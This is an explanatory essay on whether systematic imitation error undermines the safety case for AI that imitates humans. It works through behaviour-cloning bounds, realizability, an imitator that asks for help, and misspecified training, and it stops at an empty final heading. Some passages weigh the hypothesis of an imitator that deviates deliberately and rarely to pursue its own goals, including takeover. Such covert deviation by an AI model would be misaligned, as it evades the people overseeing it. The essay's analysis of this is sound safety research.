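# Does systematic imitation error undermine the safety argument for AI that imitates humans?

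## What is the safety argument for imitating humans, and where does error enter it?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from examples of someone else acting. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters and game-playing programs. The first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word of human text, is also a form of imitation learning. Engineers usually choose this method because showing a machine what to do is often easier than writing down what counts as success. People who worry about advanced AI also see a safety advantage. Many of the disasters they fear involve a system that pursues an objective by means no person would use, and a system that acts only as a person would should not do that.

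No copy is exact, however. Defenders and skeptics of this argument mostly agree that a perfect imitation of a decent human would be about as safe as the human, but they disagree about what the errors in an imperfect imitation look like and how much harm they could do. Below, "demonstrator" means the human whose behaviour the system copies, and "imitator" means the system.

### The argument from resemblance

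Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, gave the idea an early and very plain form. Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, describes a "copycat", a system that works out how its user would act at each point and then acts the same way. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". You can be confident that it will not hatch a scheme to take over the world, unless that is what you would do in its place. To make sense of "in its place", Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, with the same outputs available. If the user can see things that the machine cannot, the machine predicts the user's behaviour as well as its own sensors allow. (Christiano ends up rejecting the proposal, because machines and people have different abilities and exact mimicry is out of reach.)

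The fullest recent defence of the safety argument is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, 2025). They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this. Cohen and Hutter do not offer this as a proof, but they think it makes the opposite conclusion surprising enough that anyone who defends it should argue carefully for every step.

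The argument has two premises, which need different kinds of support. One is that humans do not cause such disasters. The evidence for this comes from people with ordinary human powers, which is a slight weakness because the imitators would not have ordinary powers. In an earlier forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argues for optimism on the grounds that imitators could think much faster than a person and that we could make very many of them. Nobody has data on how a person behaves under those conditions.

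Error enters the argument through its other premise, that the imitation is good. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Cole Wyeth argues that a model of you contains your values, so running the model pursues those values in the way you would. Wyeth says this is safe only if the model keeps acting like you in new circumstances and over long runs, and grants that this is hard to achieve.

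Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that today's leading language models are not pure imitators. Developers start with a purely predictive "base policy" and then train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results, with a penalty for straying too far from the base policy. The argument from resemblance therefore applies directly to the base policy but only indirectly to the finished model.

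### A researcher's keystrokes

Suppose a laboratory records one researcher's screen and every keystroke and click for several years, then trains a model to produce the next keystroke. Meta has already collected similar data. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. It wanted real examples of how people use computers, including how they use dropdown menus. By mid-September, Meta had suspended the programme after workers protested and an internal leak exposed the collected data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

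The imaginary researcher can illustrate the standard terms of imitation learning theory. Each keystroke or click is an action. The situation in which it occurs is what is on the screen and everything that has happened so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The researcher has a policy in the sense that at any moment there is some chance of typing "e", some chance of opening the email program, and so on. A trajectory is the complete sequence of situations and actions in one run of a task, such as one working day. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in a trajectory. If the researcher presses 20,000 keys in a day, a one-day task has a horizon of 20,000, and a project of sixty working days has a horizon of 1.2 million.

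Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train the imitator. It treats the recordings as a prediction exercise and looks for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If $s$ stands for a situation and $a$ for the action the researcher took in it, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{\text{recorded days}} \;\; \sum_{\text{steps in the day}} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

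Next-token prediction is the special case of imitation learning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*).

In the formula, $\Pi$ is the model class, the set of all policies that the training method can produce. For a neural network, it contains one policy for every possible setting of the network's internal numbers. Theorists call the problem realizable if the set contains the researcher's own policy, and misspecified if it doesn't.

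Much of the reassuring theory assumes realizability, meaning that the set of policies available to the imitator includes the demonstrator's. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state this as their first assumption. Cohen's forum post likewise picks the imitator from a set of policies "which includes the truth". Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, assume almost nothing about the environment, but they assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known countable class. This assumption is harmless in theory, where the class can include every computable policy, but it is strong for any network that someone could actually train.

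### Three sources of error

An imitator can differ from the researcher because it has had too little data. The researcher may have restored a corrupted database only once in years of recording, and one example is not enough to determine what they would do next time. More recordings reduce this error.

It can also differ because the training was imperfect. The search for the best network weights may stop early or get stuck, and so miss a better policy in the class. Better optimisation and more computing power reduce this error.

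The researcher's policy may instead be outside the class. Suppose the model takes in only the last hour of activity. On Monday an email warns the researcher that a dataset is faulty, and on Thursday the researcher avoids it. The model can't distinguish a Thursday after a warning from a Thursday without one, so it must give the same probabilities on both. If half of such Thursdays follow a warning, the best it can do is use the faulty dataset about half the time. More recordings would not help. Rohatgi and colleagues give this kind of example, in which the demonstrator uses the full history and the model sees only the present state. They also give the example of a model too small for what it is copying, such as the distribution of all the text on the internet.

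So only a model class without the demonstrator's policy leaves an error that survives unlimited data and perfect training. This is the error floor. Rohatgi and colleagues write it as

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2 = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}),$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the demonstrator's policy, $P^\pi$ is the probability distribution over whole trajectories when policy $\pi$ acts, and $D_H$ is a measure of distance that the next part defines. Any method that picks its answer from $\Pi$ ends up with at least this much error. The floor belongs to the class, though, so a larger model or one with a longer memory may have a lower one.

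### From a small distance to a small risk

Judging how good an imitation is requires measuring the distance between the human's probability distribution and the imitator's, and three measures are common. Suppose that before submitting a long computation, the researcher runs a test 90% of the time and the imitator runs it 80% of the time. Otherwise, each skips it.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event, which here is 0.1. It also measures how easily one could tell the two apart. A judge who sees one decision, equally likely to have come from either distribution, can guess its source correctly at most 55% of the time, which is one half plus half the total variation distance.

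Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. It is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, which is about 0.14 here. Under this definition, it is at most $\sqrt 2$ and never smaller than the total variation.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, taken over outcomes from the distribution named first. It is about 0.037 from researcher to imitator and about 0.044 from imitator to researcher, so the order matters. If the researcher never skipped the test and the imitator sometimes did, the divergence from imitator to researcher would be infinite, because the ratio would involve division by zero.

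The safety argument now fits on one line. Let $E$ be a disaster, meaning any set of trajectories one wants to avoid, and let $P_{\text{dem}}$ and $P_{\text{imi}}$ be the distributions over whole trajectories when the demonstrator and the imitator act in the same environment. Then

$$P_{\text{imi}}(E) = P_{\text{dem}}(E) + \big[P_{\text{imi}}(E) - P_{\text{dem}}(E)\big] \le P_{\text{dem}}(E) + \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{imi}}, P_{\text{dem}}).$$

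The bracket is the difference in probability for one event, and total variation is by definition the largest such difference, so the inequality holds for any disaster. Rohatgi and colleagues use a version with Hellinger distance in place of total variation, which lets theorems about Hellinger distance be applied to safety.

Christiano had made the same point in words years before. Yudkowsky (2015), replying to Christiano on the website Arbital, quotes a "weak claim" about a system that acts on predictions of its user's orders instead of asking for them. The claim is that such a system will fail catastrophically only if its predictions are inaccurate or a system that asked the real user would have failed too. Each condition corresponds to a term in the inequality.

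This bound is elementary mathematics and nobody disputes it, but it can allow a risk far above the human's. Suppose the researcher irrecoverably destroys the laboratory's data in one session out of 100,000, and the total variation distance between the researcher's sessions and the imitator's is 0.02. The bound on the imitator's risk is then 0.02001, or about one session in fifty, which is roughly two thousand times the human rate. An imitator that behaves exactly like the researcher in 98% of sessions and deletes everything in the other 2% meets this bound with equality.

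The inequality can also provide no useful guarantee when the imitator's errors are harmless. Suppose the imitator differs from the researcher only in mistyping 1.5% of keystrokes instead of 1%. Over a day of 20,000 keystrokes, the imitator would make about 300 typos and the researcher about 200. Counting typos would distinguish the two almost every time, so the total variation between their days is above 0.99 and the bound is uninformative.

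The harmless case and the disastrous one differ in the kind of error, which total variation does not measure. Someone who argues from "the errors are small" to "disasters will be rare" therefore needs an extra premise. That premise, the noise assumption, is that whatever error remains in an imitator is, in the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy's phrase, "an error term that behaves like random noise". Kosoy was warning that a network with as many parameters as the brain might still be unable to represent something that approximates the brain up to an error of this kind. Someone who treats the size of an error as a guide to its harm relies on something like the noise assumption. In the discussion under Cohen's post, for example, someone defending imitation replied that small to moderate errors in modelling human values "don't seem world-ending".

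If the assumption is true, the imitator's errors are very unlikely to combine into a harmful plan. For example, suppose a plan requires ten particular wrong actions, each of which the imitator takes by mistake 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all ten occur together with probability $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. But no theorem guarantees that an imitator's errors are random, and there are four ways in which they might not be.

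The errors may depend on one another. If a single misunderstanding produces all ten wrong actions, the probability of the plan can be as high as 1%. One error can also lead to others. If the imitator saves its results in the wrong folder, it then works among files the researcher never had open, where the recordings are less of a guide. Foster and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which small early deviations lead the learner into situations where it imitates less accurately. The classic example is a self-driving car that drifts slowly off the road. Cohen and colleagues add that much of life can't be restarted, and give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email, where a damaged relationship "cannot be rebooted".

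Errors may also be concentrated in rare, high-stakes situations. Suppose one keystroke in 100,000 confirms something irreversible, and the imitator gets exactly those keystrokes wrong. Its average error rate is only 0.001%, but at 20,000 keystrokes a day it does irreversible damage about once every five working days. Behaviour cloning does little to prevent this, because its objective weights every recorded keystroke equally and the recordings contain very few irreversible ones.

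Imitation error can also push consistently in one direction. Yudkowsky imagines something important that a human would say at least once in a hundred rounds of giving commands. In any single round, the best guess is that the human won't say it, so a system that always acts on its best guess never does. Each prediction is reasonable, but never saying it in all hundred rounds is catastrophic. Yudkowsky expects Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice the long silence and give the remark a high probability by the hundredth round. That may be true, but a system that only partly captures human behaviour might well miss the silence, and there may be a gradual decline rather than a final round. Choosing actions at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities would fix this example, but it would not fix a model that always gives the remark too low a probability.

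Finally, some process inside the imitator may depart from human behaviour when, and only when, doing so advances a goal of its own. These departures could be extremely rare and still come at the worst possible moments, so a low average error would not show that the imitator is safe. Cohen and Hutter set out to rebut six arguments, most of which include an account of how such a process could arise, and they judge every one of these accounts implausible.

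## What can be proved when the model class contains the human's policy?

If the model class contains the researcher's policy, there is no error floor, and theorists have proved two strong results. One is about behaviour cloning from a fixed set of recordings, and the other is about a more cautious imitator that can stop and ask the human what to do.

### Learning from recordings

For years the standard view was that behaviour cloning gets much worse as tasks get longer. The older analysis starts from the imitator's average error rate per step and assumes the worst case, in which each error spoils every later step. If loss can occur at every step, the total loss can then grow with the square of the number of steps.

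Foster and colleagues showed that this is too pessimistic for behaviour cloning as defined above, when the demonstrator's policy is in the class. With $n$ independent recorded trajectories and $|\Pi|$ policies in the class, the learned policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear on the right side. The left side is a distance between whole trajectories, so it already includes any later damage from early errors.

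Length drops out because of what the training objective measures. The probability of a recorded day is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for whatever appears on the screen next. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P^{\pi}(\text{day}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + \text{terms that are the same for every } \pi.$$

So the policy that best predicts the individual keystrokes also gives the recorded days, taken whole, the highest probability. Behaviour cloning therefore chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies based on $n$ days of data, and each day counts as one observation however many keystrokes it contains.

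The bound comes from limiting the chance that a wrong policy is selected. Take a policy whose distribution over days lies at squared Hellinger distance $d^2$ from the researcher's. For each recorded day, divide the probability under the wrong policy by the probability under the researcher's, and take the square root. The average is $1-d^2/2$. Over $n$ independent days, the product of these square roots has average $(1-d^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nd^2/2}$. The wrong policy can be selected only if the product is at least 1, and the chance of that is no larger than the product's average. Summing over the class, the chance that any policy at distance $d$ or more is selected is at most $|\Pi|e^{-nd^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $d^2$ gives the bound.

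The argument depends on realizability because it compares every wrong policy with the researcher's own. If the model class does not contain the researcher's policy, the highest-ranked policy only has to do better than other wrong policies, and the argument no longer limits how far it can be from the researcher's.

Suppose the class has a million policies, the laboratory has recorded 10,000 days, and we accept a 1% chance that the guarantee fails. Then $\log(10^8)$ is 18.4 and the bound is 0.0037, so the Hellinger and total variation distances are both at most 0.061. These bounds hold whether a day has 200 keystrokes or 20,000.

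Foster and colleagues also use an inequality that converts the distance into a risk. For any event $E$,

$$P_{\text{imi}}(E) \le 2\,P_{\text{dem}}(E) + D_H^2.$$

If the researcher destroys the laboratory's data on one day in 100,000, the imitator does so on at most about one day in 270. The total variation bound would have allowed one day in 16. The new bound is still 370 times the researcher's rate, and almost all of it comes from the distance term. Reducing that term to one in 100,000 would take 3.7 million recorded days.

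If the researcher always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues show that the chance of the imitator departing from the researcher's choice at any point in the day is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, a bound of 1.5% here. On at least 98.5% of days, the imitator makes every choice the researcher would, so there is no early mistake to cause later ones.

### The conditions on the guarantee

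The number $n$ counts whole trajectories. If the laboratory wants the imitator to carry out sixty-day projects instead of single days of work, the same 10,000 days of recordings make up only 166 trajectories. The bound on the squared distance rises to 0.22, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.47. For a fixed amount of recording, the bound on the squared distance grows in proportion to the length of the task.

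The bound can also depend on length through the size of the class. If the imitator had to learn a separate rule for each of 20,000 steps, with ten possible rules per step, the class would contain $10^{20{,}000}$ policies. The bound would be 9.2, which is useless because the squared distance can never exceed 2. Neural networks usually avoid this by using the same weights at every step, but their classes are still enormous. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ settings, and guaranteeing a squared distance of 0.01 would then require about 2.2 trillion recorded days. That count is crude because many settings behave almost identically, and Foster and colleagues have a finer version of the theorem that uses this. Even so, a guarantee that is independent of the horizon can require a lot of data.

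Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a simulated walking figure and of a program playing the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the horizon, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. In a third task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the imitator got worse as the strings got longer. The expert network's weights also grew with string length, which suggests that longer strings required a more complex policy.

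The expert in each of these tests was a neural network, and the imitator had the same architecture with fresh weights. Foster and colleagues chose this design to ensure realizability. The experiments are good evidence that the theorem describes real training when its main assumption is true. They included no human demonstrators, so we can't learn from them how often the assumption is true of people.

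The recordings must also show the policy that one wants to copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert whose every action has a small chance $\eta$ of being replaced by noise, and a learner who wants to match the expert without the noise. They proved that a learner with only recordings may need exponentially more of them as the horizon $H$ grows, roughly in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, which is about 23,000 with 1% noise and 1,000 steps. This can happen if any slip leads somewhere from which there is no way back. Then only a recording with no slips shows what the expert does at the last step, and such recordings are very rare.

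This matters less for the safety argument than it might seem, because the argument promises only an imitator about as safe as the human, including the human's slips. But the theorem of Foster and colleagues does not guarantee that training on recordings of ordinary office work will produce a researcher who never slips.

Their theorem also assumes that the imitator works in the same environment as the demonstrator. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out that if the environment changes, even unlimited recordings from the old one may not determine what the expert would do in the new one. Their algorithm picks one policy and a small set of others, all of which agree with every recording. It follows the first policy until one of the others would act differently, then stops. To choose the set, it also needs to see which situations the expert meets in the new environment,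 though not what the expert does in them. The guarantee does not explicitly depend on the horizon, but their main results again assume that the expert's policy is in the class. They also ignore any harm that occurs after the imitator stops, which is reasonable for a car that can pull over but less so for a researcher's assistant halfway through moving a database.

### An imitator that asks for help

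The guarantee for behaviour cloning relies on many independent days, each with a fresh start. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for an imitator that learns as it acts in a world that never restarts. The demonstrator may act partly at random, but the demonstrator's true policy must be among the imitator's candidate models.

Each model on the list begins with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. It learns nothing about the demonstrator from its own actions.

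Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the model itself and all those ranked above it. The designer sets $\alpha$, and a smaller value keeps more models. For each possible action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses what is left over to ask the demonstrator. The probability of asking is

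$$\theta = 1 - \sum_{a} \min_{\pi \in \text{kept}} \pi(a \mid \text{history}).$$

Suppose three kept models assign probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95% to the researcher running a test before a long computation. The imitator runs the test with probability 80%, the lowest of the three, and skips it with probability 5%, the lowest that any of the models assigns to skipping. With the remaining 15% probability, it asks the researcher.

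The method's safety comes from taking the minimum of the probabilities that the kept models assign to each action. If the demonstrator's true policy is among those models, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An action that the demonstrator would never take gets probability zero, however high a probability the other models give it. If we also count the cases in which the demonstrator answers a question, the overall probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would have been with the demonstrator in charge.

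Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who looks after three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the agent decides whether it should have each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown numbers with three possible values each, or 531,441 possible agents, and the real agent is one of them. A client leaves if the restaurants chosen for them become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the real agent's.

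With $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$, the imitator consulted the agent an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps across 20 runs, and no client ever left. In most steps no client wants anything and all the models agree, so it is fairer to count only the roughly 12,300 requests. The imitator consulted the agent on about 4% of those. In the run that Cohen and colleagues describe in detail, the imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. For one combination of features, the agent's own probability was 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11 because one of the kept models gave that value.

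The toy example shows the method working when the list contains the truth by construction. The theorems cover every case in which it does.

The first theorem limits how much the imitator asks. Add up the cubes of the probabilities of asking over the imitator's whole unending life. The expected total is finite, and at most

$$s = |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the prior weight on the true policy. The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but its questions must become rarer and rarer. Without a result like this the others would be trivial, since an imitator that always asks is just the demonstrator.

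By another theorem, the true policy stays among the kept models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. This follows from the standard result that, if the demonstrator acts according to one of the models, Bayesian updating never raises the expected value of 1 divided by that model's weight. This ratio starts at $1/w$, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$.

If the true policy does stay in the set, two further guarantees compare what happens when the imitator acts with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted. Both require that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. This condition would fail if, for example, a client left on learning that a machine wrote the email.

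One result bounds the KL divergence from the imitator's history to the demonstrator's. The bound grows as $t^{2/3}$ in the number of steps $t$, so the average divergence per step goes to zero while the bound on the total keeps rising. In response to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's forum post about the paper, a commenter asked how much data would bring the total close to zero. Cohen answered that no amount of data would bring this bound close to zero.

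The other theorem, which Cohen and colleagues call "Preserving Unlikeliness", matters most for safety. It shows that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting. Earlier theory usually assumed a limit on how bad an outcome could be, but this theorem needs no such limit, so it can apply to disasters of any size.

### Putting numbers into the rare-event bound

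The constant $s$ determines how improbable is "sufficiently improbable". In a very easy case, with two possible actions, a prior weight of 0.01 on the true policy, $\alpha = 0.0001$, and a task of 100 steps, $s$ is $2 \times 10^{12} \times 2{,}412$, or about $4.8 \times 10^{15}$.

Let $p_{\text{dem}}$ be the probability of a bad event with the demonstrator in charge. Let $p_{\text{imi}}$ be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy is still among the kept models. The proof comes down to the inequality

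$$p_{\text{imi}}\,\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t^2 s}{p_{\text{imi}}}\right)^{1/3}\right] \le p_{\text{dem}}.$$

Setting $p_{\text{imi}}$ to 1 shows where the guarantee starts to exclude anything. Then $t^2 s$ is $4.8 \times 10^{19}$, and its cube root is about 3.64 million. The bound on the imitator's risk therefore falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about $e^{-3.64\text{ million}}$, a decimal with about 1.6 million zeros after the point. To guarantee a risk below 1%, the theorem requires that probability to be under about $e^{-17\text{ million}}$.

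Nobody could estimate such a probability for a human, and the disasters people worry about are all far more likely than that. Cohen and colleagues have proved that the bound on the imitator's risk goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero. They describe this as the first result of its kind for a world without restarts, but it does not give a risk figure that anyone could use.

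Most of the looseness comes from the step in the proof that uses the theorem on asking to bound the sum of the probabilities of asking. In this example that bound is 3.64 million, although 100 probabilities can't add up to more than 100. A much simpler argument gives a far tighter result. Each step multiplies the probability of a history by at most $1+\theta$, which is at most 2, so 100 steps multiply it by at most $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. This excludes events with a probability below about $10^{-30}$ under the demonstrator, which is still too weak to be useful. With these settings, the published bound becomes tighter than the simple one only after about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ steps, or two billion years at 20,000 keystrokes a day.

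The true policy may also drop out of the kept models, in which case none of this applies. The bound on this probability, $\alpha/w$, is 1% here, so the theorems cannot bound the total risk below 1%. Setting $\alpha$ to $10^{-8}$ would lower this limit to one in a million, but it would also raise the 3.64 million in the exponent to 36 billion.

The algorithm probably performs much better than its guarantees. In the travel agency, if all the models start with equal weight, the theorem on asking allows a total of about $2 \times 10^{50}$, but the true total cannot have been much more than 487. Cohen writes in the forum post that the bounds could probably be made much tighter. A useful bound might come from the probabilities of asking themselves. If they added up to no more than 1 over a whole run, no history could be more than 2.7 times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator.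 But Cohen and colleagues explain that they can limit the asking only on average, and a rare disaster might consist of exactly those runs in which the asking goes on unusually long.

One kind of looseness may be harder to remove. A commenter on the post imagined $N$ models, one of them true, where each of the others differs from the true model at a single, different moment. The imitator has to ask a question at each of these moments, and each answer eliminates only one model, so it asks about $N$ questions, or 1 divided by the prior weight of the true model. The commenter thought that if prior weights shrink with the length of a model's description, the weight on a correct model of a human would probably be less than $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen accepted the arithmetic but found the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world, because most wrong models would be wrong early and often.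 The paper makes a similar point, that the weight on the true model grows exponentially if the imitator first watches the demonstrator for a while and many of the models disagree with what it sees. The commenter replied that the theorem would then need to assume explicitly that most wrong models err early and often. That assumption seems right for ordinary wrong models, but it is hardest to defend for models that deliberately err only rarely, which belong to a later part of the argument.

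### How much rests on the true policy

Cohen and colleagues name the need to choose $\alpha$ well and the need for "a model class that includes the truth" as the two main weaknesses of their results. They say that including the truth is infeasible in many realistic contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. In the forum post, however, Cohen notes that an imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. That makes realizability possible in principle, but does not guarantee it for any network that a laboratory actually trains.

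Other work suggests that some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor for advice in a world where some mistakes are irreparable. It proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It also gives an algorithm that does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class.

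Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that, even without realizability, the imitator will make certain bad events improbable if the best approximation to the demonstrator in the model class does. This conjecture, if true, would greatly help the safety argument, since an adequate approximation to a human is much easier to find than an exact copy.

The conjecture is reasonable, but the existing proof does not obviously extend to it. A good approximation could still keep the probability of a disastrous action low as long as it stayed among the kept models. However, the argument that a model will stay there applies only to the policy that generated the demonstrator's actions. An approximation that is slightly wrong about everyday keystrokes can steadily lose weight to a model that predicts them better but may be much worse at predicting the rare keystrokes that do irreversible damage.

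## What error remains when no available model matches the human?

Both guarantees for realizable problems require the demonstrator's policy to be in the model class, and a human's policy often won't be. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons from robotics. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. A humanoid robot has a different body from the person it copies, so it can't reproduce every movement. Even when a person demonstrates by operating a robot of the same make and model, the two robots differ slightly because of manufacturing variation and wear. The keystroke imitator has a similar problem to the car, because its recordings contain only the screen, while the researcher may also act on a colleague's remark from across the room.

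For an imitator like this, much depends on whether training finds the least bad policy in the class, and ordinary training sometimes doesn't.

### The agnostic guarantee

A guarantee is called agnostic if it holds whether or not the demonstrator's policy is in the class. The one that Rohatgi and colleagues look for is

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}) \le C_{\text{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}) + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n).$$

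The minimum on the right is the error floor, and the last term, due to limited data, goes to zero as the number of recordings $n$ grows. The approximation factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ limits how many times larger than the floor the learned policy's error can be. If it is 1, unlimited data lead to the best policy in the class. If it is larger, training may choose a worse policy when a better one is available, and more recordings won't correct the choice.

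This matters for safety because an imitator's probability of causing a disaster is at most twice the human's plus twice the squared Hellinger distance. Suppose data is unlimited and the floor for a day of 20,000 keystrokes is one in a million. The distance term then adds two in a million to the bound if the factor is 1, about one in 3,500 if it is $\sqrt{20{,}000}$ (about 141), and one in 25 if it is 20,000.

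### How training can choose the worse policy

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor for ordinary next-token prediction can grow in proportion to the horizon, even with unlimited data. Their example has only two policies in the class and translates easily to the laboratory.

Suppose there are three kinds of day. About 14% of days begin with a request from a colleague, one in 100,000 begins with a fire alarm, and the remaining 86% or so are ordinary. Policies A and B both copy the researcher perfectly on ordinary days. Policy A is also perfect on request days, but on alarm days it gives each of the researcher's keystrokes a probability of one half. Policy B is perfect on alarm days, but on request days it gets the first keystroke wrong a fifth of the time. So A departs from the researcher on one day in 100,000, and B on about one day in 36.

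Behaviour cloning chooses B because it selects the policy with the lowest log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to each recorded keystroke, summed over all keystrokes. On an alarm day, A has a loss of 0.69 on each of 20,000 keystrokes, or about 13,900. Averaged over all days, that is 0.139 per day. B has a loss of 0.22 on a single keystroke on 14% of days, for an average of 0.031 per day. More data only make the choice of B more certain. Yet the squared Hellinger distance from the researcher is 0.00002 for A and 0.029 for B, nearly 1,500 times larger.

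The two measures give different results because the squared Hellinger distance limits how much alarm days can count, while the log loss does not. However badly a policy does on those days, they add at most twice their probability to the squared Hellinger distance. Their contribution to the log loss grows with the number of keystrokes in the day.

If A gave the researcher's keystrokes on alarm days a probability of zero, its log loss would be infinite as soon as one alarm day appeared in the recordings. Training would then reject A, however rare alarm days were and however bad the alternative, which is why the factor can be infinite in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the factor is finite, of order $H \log W$, if no action is ever more than $W$ times as likely under the demonstrator as under a policy in the class.

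A real network can implement far more than two policies, and one of them may handle both requests and alarms. The example proves that the mechanism exists but provides no evidence of how often it operates in practice.

### Better methods and their limits

Rohatgi and colleagues offer two improvements to ordinary training. One addresses unrepresentative samples. If alarm days are overrepresented in the recordings by chance, training may produce a poor policy even when it would have produced a good one with unlimited data. They propose splitting the recordings into batches, training a policy on each, and using further recordings to compare the policies.

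The other method deals with very small probabilities by mixing a little of the demonstrator's own probabilities into each policy's during training, so that no single keystroke can produce an enormous loss. The resulting factor is roughly $H$, with no assumption about $W$. However, the method requires the probability that the demonstrator assigned to each recorded action. An engineer training a small model to copy a large one can look this up, but nobody can do so for a human.

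Neither improvement gets the factor below order $H$, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method of this type can do so in the worst case. Their theorem covers any objective that sums a separate loss for each step, when the class has a separate rule for each step. It holds even if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly at every step up to the one it is fitting, because the learner must still choose its rule for each step before it sees the demonstrator's later steps.

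That result is weak evidence of a practical problem, because the error floor in the case that proves it is $2^{-H}$. With 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, and multiplying it by 100 still leaves a negligible error. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and would like a stronger construction. The example with policies A and B is better evidence because its floor, though small, is much larger.

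In principle a constant factor is possible. The statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed a method, called the ρ-estimator, that compares policies in pairs. For each recorded day, let $r$ be the day's probability under one policy divided by its probability under a rival. The policy's score for that day is

$$\tau(r) = \frac{1-\sqrt r}{1+\sqrt r},$$

which always lies between $-1$ and $1$, with lower scores being better. The method averages the scores over all days and chooses the policy whose worst average against any rival is lowest.

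In the laboratory, A scores almost 1 against B on alarm days, the worst possible score, but one alarm day now counts for one point instead of 13,900. On request days, which make up 14% of days, A scores $-0.056$. Its overall average is therefore about $-0.008$, so the method chooses A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor for this method is at most 68, however long the task is.

The search is computationally difficult. A class of a million policies has about a trillion ordered pairs, and a neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies. The search also can't proceed one keystroke at a time, because each score depends on the whole day. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues have a different tournament method that, for a fixed planning horizon, also limits the imitator's loss to a fixed multiple of the smallest mismatch in the class. But it requires knowing in advance which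 situations every policy would lead to. For the researcher's imitator, that would mean knowing how every colleague and server would respond to anything the imitator might do.

### What an efficient learner can achieve

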